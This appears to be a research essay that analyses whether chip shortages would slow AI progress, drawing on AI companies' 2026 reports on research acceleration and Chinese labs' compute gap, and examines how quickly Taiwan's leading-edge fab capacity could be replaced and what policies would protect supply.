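Some algorithmic progress depends on compute growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that discovered the method during a chip shortage would get only the smaller gain until it could train larger models.

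Davidson expects this to make little difference because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. In another invented example, next year's algorithms look about three times as efficient when the company also triples its compute, but 2.5 times as efficient when it does not. Davidson has no company data on this and asks AI companies to publish some.

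A larger disagreement is about whether AI systems could speed up research so much that new chips become less important. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula like this:

research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

AI research depends on labour, including the work of AI systems, and on compute for experiments. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. With unlimited labour and fixed compute, research would speed up by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 if ρ is −0.2 but only 2 if ρ is −1. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a similar figure, about 30, for the first case. Even if compute is a bottleneck, research might therefore speed up greatly before reaching the limit.

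The data do not show how easily labour can replace compute at AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In the basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest AI models, extra labour is almost useless without extra compute.

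OpenAI's practice supports the second model. According to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that checks before a large training run now use as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. Altman still considers compute the main bottleneck, despite a recent burst of new research ideas. However, a chip halt would also stop the largest models from growing, so the compute needed to test ideas at full scale would stop rising. The second model may therefore overestimate how much a halt would hurt research.

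Automated researchers also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this compute separately from the compute used for experiments. In a shortage, a company would have to divide a fixed number of chips among running automated researchers, testing their ideas, training new models and serving customers.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. It also noted that the company's compute had grown significantly, so the record does not show that agents can replace chips. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

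OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. A forum user noticed in the report's charts that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while use of AI had risen by about 900% since July (Grendel1209, in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026). A shortage of either compute or human attention would produce this pattern.

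The evidence from other companies conflicts. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of Anthropic's speed-up but found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October and credited its latest model's unusually high score partly to more compute. But The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

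Suppose AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress and could sustain that faster rate on a fixed stock of chips. In the example above, the company's time horizon would then grow 3.3-fold in a year without new chips, almost as much as in a normal year before the speed-up. Progress would seem to be on its old trend, but the company would still be about four months behind where it would have been with both faster research and new chips.

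A rule that restricts particular models would cause less delay than a loss of chips. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power it gave to such models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other work, which offset about 85% of the drop.

### How well do Chinese laboratories do with fewer chips?

Chinese companies have worked with far less compute than American ones for years, yet their best models are only months behind. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated the gap at about six months.

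According to Epoch AI, one way companies with little compute try to keep up is by inventing more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed one that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and another that reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Scarcity encourages this because a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But Epoch AI points out that rivals with more compute can test more ideas and check whether they work at large scale.

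The Whitfill model gives a rough estimate of how far behind such a company should be. Suppose it has a tenth of an American rival's compute, and the rival's models improve at the rate in the example above. The Chinese company would be about 20 months behind if it had to discover every algorithm itself, or about ten months behind if it could use all the rival's algorithms. The actual gap seems smaller than either estimate.

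Uncounted chips could explain much of the difference. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and smuggling may have added as many as 1.6 million more. At that upper limit, a tenfold gap would shrink to about fourfold, and the lag expected if algorithms are shared would fall from ten months to six. Ownership counts also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

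Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to measure. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

China's AI progress under export controls is weak evidence that AI could keep advancing through a worldwide chip shortage. A company that is behind can study its rivals' published methods and train on their models' answers, so it needs less computing power to reach a level that others have already reached. If the leaders ran short of chips, they would have nobody to copy. China's experience is a better guide to the effects of export controls, which leave the leaders free to advance.

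### Forecasts that include war and regulation

Most forecasts of AI assume that nothing will disrupt the supply of chips. An exception is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), in which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that AI would be able by 2043 to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met.

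| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running a human-equivalent AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by frightening people | 90% |
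| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The technical and economic conditions at the top account for most of the low estimate. They alone give about 1.1%, and removing the risk of war would raise the final answer only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. The method is also fragile, because people find it hard to judge the tenth condition while imagining a world in which the first nine have come true, and slightly pessimistic answers multiply into an extremely low total. Raising just the first five probabilities by a fifth each would make the result about two and a half times as large.

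One reader welcomed the attention to war but questioned the role of TSMC, since Samsung had recently made Nvidia's chips and seemed only about one generation behind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a reply that the reader accepted, saying they did not consider TSMC indispensable but expected its loss to delay transformative AI by a few years. They thought that if such AI was likely to arrive in the five or ten years before 2043, that delay might have an even chance of pushing it past that date.

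How much a delay lowers the chance of getting advanced AI by 2043 depends on how close to that deadline it would otherwise arrive. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in the decade before 2043, a five-year delay would make it miss the deadline half the time, and a one-year delay a tenth of the time. If it would otherwise arrive around 2030, neither delay would make it miss. The sooner people expect advanced AI, the less a war would change their estimate of the chance of getting it by 2043, though a war could still change the arrival date by years.

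In another forum debate about Taiwan and AI timelines, one post warned that a war could set the chip industry back by a decade or more. A commenter wondered whether stopping the fabs would matter with so many chips already in use, and thought it too extreme to assume that the world's computing power doubles every 18 months. The stock of AI compute now doubles about every nine months, so a war would prevent more growth in AI compute than the commenter assumed, even if every existing data centre kept running.

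## How quickly could lost fabrication be replaced?

If a war destroyed Taiwan's leading-edge fabs, the rest of the world would need at least three years to replace their output, and probably about five. The three-year figure comes from a 2021 estimate, made before AI dominated demand for advanced chips, and it leaves out most of what is needed to turn replacement wafers into AI chips. Fabs that were idle but undamaged could restart much sooner.

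### What governments worried about in 2021

The main idea comes from a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence", in which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks give power to any state with legal authority over their central points. In Akimitsu's summary, such a state can deny its adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from whatever passes through (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about banking messages and internet traffic, but American controls on chipmaking equipment are a clear example of the chokepoint effect.

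In January 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that American companies contributed 39% of the value of the chip supply chain, allies and partners 53%, and China 6%. They wanted the United States and its allies to use this leverage to keep China dependent on them.

In its supply-chain review of June 2021, the White House was more concerned about America's own dependence. The country's share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, and the White House asked Congress for at least $50 billion. The Boston Consulting Group had estimated in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that a programme of this size would bring the country 19 advanced fabs in ten years, twice as many as it would otherwise get. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing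 subsidies and a 25% tax credit.

The best-known estimate, from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), is that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion if they stopped permanently. The report is by BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers and was lobbying for subsidies. It also considers having every region make all its own chips, but dismisses this as theoretical because it would cost $900 billion to $1.2 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

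### What newer work has changed

The $350 billion figure is probably now too low. BCG and SIA put the annual revenue of all of Taiwan's foundries at $42 billion, but TSMC alone expects about $176 billion in 2026. Some of that growth comes from higher prices, so the cost of replacement may not have quadrupled.

TSMC's spending in Arizona is a better guide to the cost of replacement. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in the state once it completes its announced fabs. TSMC now puts the cost of the whole Arizona plan at $265 billion. At the same cost per unit of capacity, duplicating the other 70% would take about $620 billion. If the 30% doesn't include the latest $100 billion of investment, which is possible, the estimate falls to about $385 billion. Both estimates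 are rough because some of the money pays for packaging plants and older processes.

The OECD has since improved the data. Its December 2025 paper, *The chip landscape*, draws on a database of 1,433 fabs and sorts them by the kind of chip they can make. Of the 48 fabs that can make processors below 20 nanometres, 96% make nothing else. The OECD concludes that fabs can rarely replace one another, which limits what a government can do after a disruption. For example, China has more capacity for older processors than any other country, but the fabs that make them could not replace TSMC's.

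The same data show how far new construction would spread production of these processors.

| Capacity below 20 nanometres (million wafers a month, converted to 8-inch size) | In operation, September 2025 | Planned or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| United States | 0.84 | 0.62 |

If companies built all of this planned capacity, American capacity would rise from 54% of Taiwan's to 72%. That overstates the gain for AI, because much of the American capacity uses processes too old for AI chips or belongs to Intel. The OECD also counts a fab as planned even if construction will not start for five years or more.

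A country can expand its fabrication capacity a lot without increasing its share of world capacity much. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that American capacity would triple between 2022 and 2032, but that its share of world capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%, because other countries are building too.

### What would hold up replacement?

Construction takes the longest. TSMC (2026) told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. McKinsey's *Strategies to lead in the semiconductor world* puts a significant expansion of an existing fab at only about a year, so the first extra wafers would come from fabs that Intel, Samsung and TSMC already run outside Taiwan.

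Machines could be the next constraint. ASML has been selling roughly 50 EUV machines a year. If replacing Taiwan's lines took 150, ASML would need three years to supply them, and no other fab could expand in the meantime. On its October earnings call, TSMC described equipment supply as tight even without an emergency, according to a transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

Once the machines are in place, engineers still have to get the new line working. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* cites a Nikkei report that this can take up to a year, and longer for the most advanced chips, which go through more than 1,000 manufacturing steps. BCG and SIA estimate that a fab employs 3,000 to 6,000 people, mostly skilled technicians. When TSMC ran short of experienced installers in Arizona in 2023, it flew in workers from Taiwan, which it might not be able to do after a war.

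Nvidia would have to redesign its chips before Intel or Samsung could make them, because engineers design each chip for one foundry's process. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that changing foundries takes about five years, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the processor for its 2015 iPhone, so a company can use two foundries if it plans to from the start.

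A loss confined to Taiwan would leave South Korea's memory fabs intact, but it could still reduce the supply of HBM because TSMC makes some of the base dies, the control chips at the bottom of each memory stack. Samsung can make its own base dies, while SK Hynix relies on TSMC for those in its latest generation of HBM.

Packaging is already scarce. Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival method from Intel. But packaging lines are quicker to build than fabs. TSMC increased its packaging capacity about fivefold in two years, so a determined effort elsewhere might replace most of the lost packaging before the new fabs were ready.

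Losing Taiwan would also slow improvements in chips. TSMC starts each new process there because the production engineers need to work closely with its researchers. Wei says that developing a new process and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years. If the researchers could not leave Taiwan, the Arizona fabs might keep running for years without getting a newer process.

Companies might also hesitate to build a replacement fab, because it would have to compete with Taiwan's fabs if they restarted. Governments would probably have to guarantee purchases before anyone knew whether the original fabs had survived. After three years of AI chip output 90% below trend, the world's compute stock would be about two years behind.

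### Building times in Taiwan, the United States and Japan

A study of American permit rules by CSET's John VerWey compared fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Of the three countries, Japan built fabs the fastest.

| Country | Average time from start of construction to production | A recent TSMC fab |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | Kumamoto, April 2022 to December 2024: 32 months, for older processes |
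| Taiwan | 654 days | Tainan, January 2018 to spring 2020: about 27 months |
| United States | 736 days | Phoenix, April 2021 to late 2024: about 43 months |

The average time to build a fab in the United States also rose, from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, by VerWey's count. He attributed part of the increase to overlapping federal, state and local permits. Taiwan also has construction firms that build one fab after another, often on sites that already have power, water and suppliers. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should be in volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement.

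A fab can start late for reasons other than slow construction, as TSMC's second Arizona fab shows. In 2022 TSMC expected it to open in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*. The company later postponed the opening to 2028, then brought it forward because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported in January. Production is now due in the third quarter of 2027. The building was finished in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but TSMC planned to start installing machines only in the summer of 2026. In an emergency, TSMC could probably have started production a year earlier by installing the machines as soon as the building was ready, if ASML and other suppliers could have delivered them.

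Japan's record may also overstate how quickly it can build fabs. Kumamoto's first fab makes older chips using processes that TSMC already knew well. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists construction of the second as stalled, though TSMC said in October that its plan to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2028 was going well.

### What is running and what is only planned

Outside Taiwan, there is much less leading-edge capacity in operation than the announcements suggest.

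| Project | In operation | Under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | One 4-nanometre fab | 3-nanometre fab due in 2027; two fabs for 2 nanometres and below under construction; several more, and packaging plants, without firm dates |
| TSMC, Japan | One fab for older processes | 3-nanometre fab due in 2028 |
| Samsung, Texas | An older fab in Austin | Leading-edge fab in Taylor, first due in 2024 and later postponed to 2026 |
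| Intel, United States | Arizona fab for its 2-nanometre-class process | Ohio fabs, postponed to 2030 or later |
| Rapidus, Japan | Pilot line for 2 nanometres | Volume production planned for 2027 |
| TSMC, Germany | None | Fab for 12- to 28-nanometre chips |

In 2022, TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to process a combined 600,000 wafers a year. Wei said in July that the rest of the $265 billion had no firm timetable and that the pace would depend on demand. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas and talking to Elon Musk's Terafab project about running a fab there or elsewhere. Over the next several years it plans to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 70% of its new plants will be exposed to the loss of Taiwan that governments fear.

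Intel and Samsung are the most important alternatives to TSMC because they own their manufacturing processes, but neither has yet made leading AI processors in large numbers on its newest process. The American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, partly by converting subsidies into shares. The Japanese government largely finances Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 and has never made chips in volume.

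The European Chips Act of 2023 has done little for AI chips. It aims to give the EU 20% of the world market by 2030 (BCG, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, 2024), but EU auditors forecast in 2025 that the share would reach only 11.7%. Intel abandoned its planned leading-edge fab in Germany, and TSMC's German fab will make chips for cars and industry.

### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

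The Trump administration has added the threat of tariffs to the subsidies. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% duty on a narrow set of advanced AI chips, exempted chips going into American data centres, and said broader duties might follow. Under a trade deal reached the same month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion.

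The deal links chip imports to construction. While a Taiwanese company is building an American fab, it can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip duties. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company planning 40,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 100,000 a month duty-free during construction and 60,000 afterwards. This rewards larger plans, but the lower allowance after completion gives the company little reason to finish early, so the pressure to finish has to come from the limit on the approved construction period.

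Congress raised the CHIPS Act's tax credit to 35% in 2025 but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. Companies therefore have a strong reason to break ground by then, even on fabs they will equip much later.

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. David Feith, a former White House official, said permits and labour rules could also hold Taiwanese companies back (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

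### Duplicate fabs, stockpiles, spare capacity or allies?

| Policy | Cost | Time until it helps | Protects best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate fabs abroad | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Three to five years or more | Long or permanent loss of Taiwan | Useless for AI without packaging and memory |
| Stockpiles | Low for materials; high for AI chips | Months | Short embargoes and delays | Run out; AI chips lose value in storage |
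| Spare capacity | Billions of dollars a year for each idle fab | Months, once it exists | Loss of one fab or company | Idle lines lose staff and experience |
| Allied coordination | Low | Days to months | Shortages that some countries can cover for others | Governments may keep scarce goods for themselves |

Of these options, only duplicate fabs could replace Taiwan's output for long. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the next few years, or $5 billion to $7 billion a year on its 2026 revenue. Bloomberg's assumptions imply that in a year-long blockade, missing chips would directly cost the world about $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion. If overseas fabs could prevent a third of that loss, they would be worth their extra cost even with only about a 1% chance of a blockade each year. Most of the benefit would go to TSMC's customers and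 their customers, which is a reason for governments to pay part of the extra cost.

A stockpile of finished AI chips would be nearly pointless. If Nvidia always kept three months of output in a warehouse, data centres would get every chip three months late, so even in normal times they would face much of the delay the stockpile was meant to prevent. When production stopped, they would receive chips that could already have been running, and newer designs might be better by then.

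Stockpiles work better for gases, chemicals and spare parts, which are cheap compared with the chips that depend on them. Some of these keep poorly, including helium, as became clear during the Gulf war, and photoresist, which has a limited shelf life. In February 2026 the American government announced Project Vault, a critical minerals reserve worth about $12 billion. It would help against a Chinese embargo but not against the loss of a fab.

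Keeping a leading-edge fab idle as a reserve would be very expensive. Spread over five years, a $20 billion fab costs $4 billion a year before wages and electricity, and its engineers could not improve the manufacturing process without making chips. A cheaper approach would be to use phone and laptop lines outside Taiwan as the reserve. AI companies could prepare a version of their main chip for Intel or Samsung and have a small batch made every year. Designing a second version might cost several hundred million dollars, but in a crisis the foundry could start making AI wafers at once instead of after years of redesign. Because the lines are so full, this would still reduce the supply of phone chips.

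Governments can coordinate before they build replacement fabs. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* recommends diversifying supply and sharing market information, and the OECD wants like-minded countries to develop better data together. During the 2026 gas shortage, Japan and South Korea reportedly gave up LNG cargoes so that Taiwan could keep its fabs running. Sharing finished AI chips would be harder, because American companies would want all of them. How to divide scarce EUV machines among replacement fabs would matter more than almost any other decision in the first year, and governments could agree on it in advance.

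### Do subsidies only move the chokepoint?

Critics of subsidies point out that a fab in Arizona still depends on ASML, on Japanese chemicals and on TSMC itself. AI chip output can be no larger than the scarcest component allows:

AI chips = the smallest of the numbers that processors, memory and packaging would each allow

Doubling Arizona's wafer output would therefore not increase the supply of AI chips during a blockade if the wafers still had to be packaged in Taiwan. Feith wants the United States to bring home production of packaging, circuit boards and older chips as well, partly so that China cannot use its position in older chips as leverage, as it did with rare earths.

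If TSMC made all of a market's chips in Taiwan and moved 30% of production to the United States, the concentration index would fall from 10,000 to 5,800 by country but stay at 10,000 by company, because TSMC would still own all the fabs. Moving production abroad protects customers from an attack on Taiwan, but not from a mistake at TSMC or a shortage of EUV machines. It also gives the US government the kind of power that Farrell and Newman described, so other countries may not consider the move an improvement.

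Akimitsu is more hopeful about industrial policy for minerals, because it is their refining that is concentrated, rather than the ore deposits. A government can build refineries for gallium, which is found in common aluminium ores. ASML's lead in lithography is harder to reproduce, since it comes from decades of engineering and from suppliers that no other company has. Subsidies are therefore most useful where a second supplier already knows how to do the work, as Intel does in packaging.

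### Would moving fabs abroad endanger Taiwan?

There is little sign yet that building fabs abroad weakens Taiwan's silicon shield, though Taiwan's opposition politicians and some American analysts worry that each one does. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, said at the forum Fan reported on that anyone who thinks Taiwan's chip industry is being hollowed out has not been to Hsinchu or Tainan in a very long time. TSMC's plans support his view, since most of its new fabs will be in Taiwan and all of its newest processes will start there.

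The objection will become stronger in the 2030s if Arizona gets 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity and the packaging to go with it. American AI companies could then survive a blockade by losing much of their chip supply instead of nearly all of it. That would reduce China's ability to threaten them, but Washington would also lose less by staying out of a war. Taiwan's government can limit that risk by keeping research and the newest process in Taiwan, but a war would then still destroy the part of the industry that takes longest to replace.
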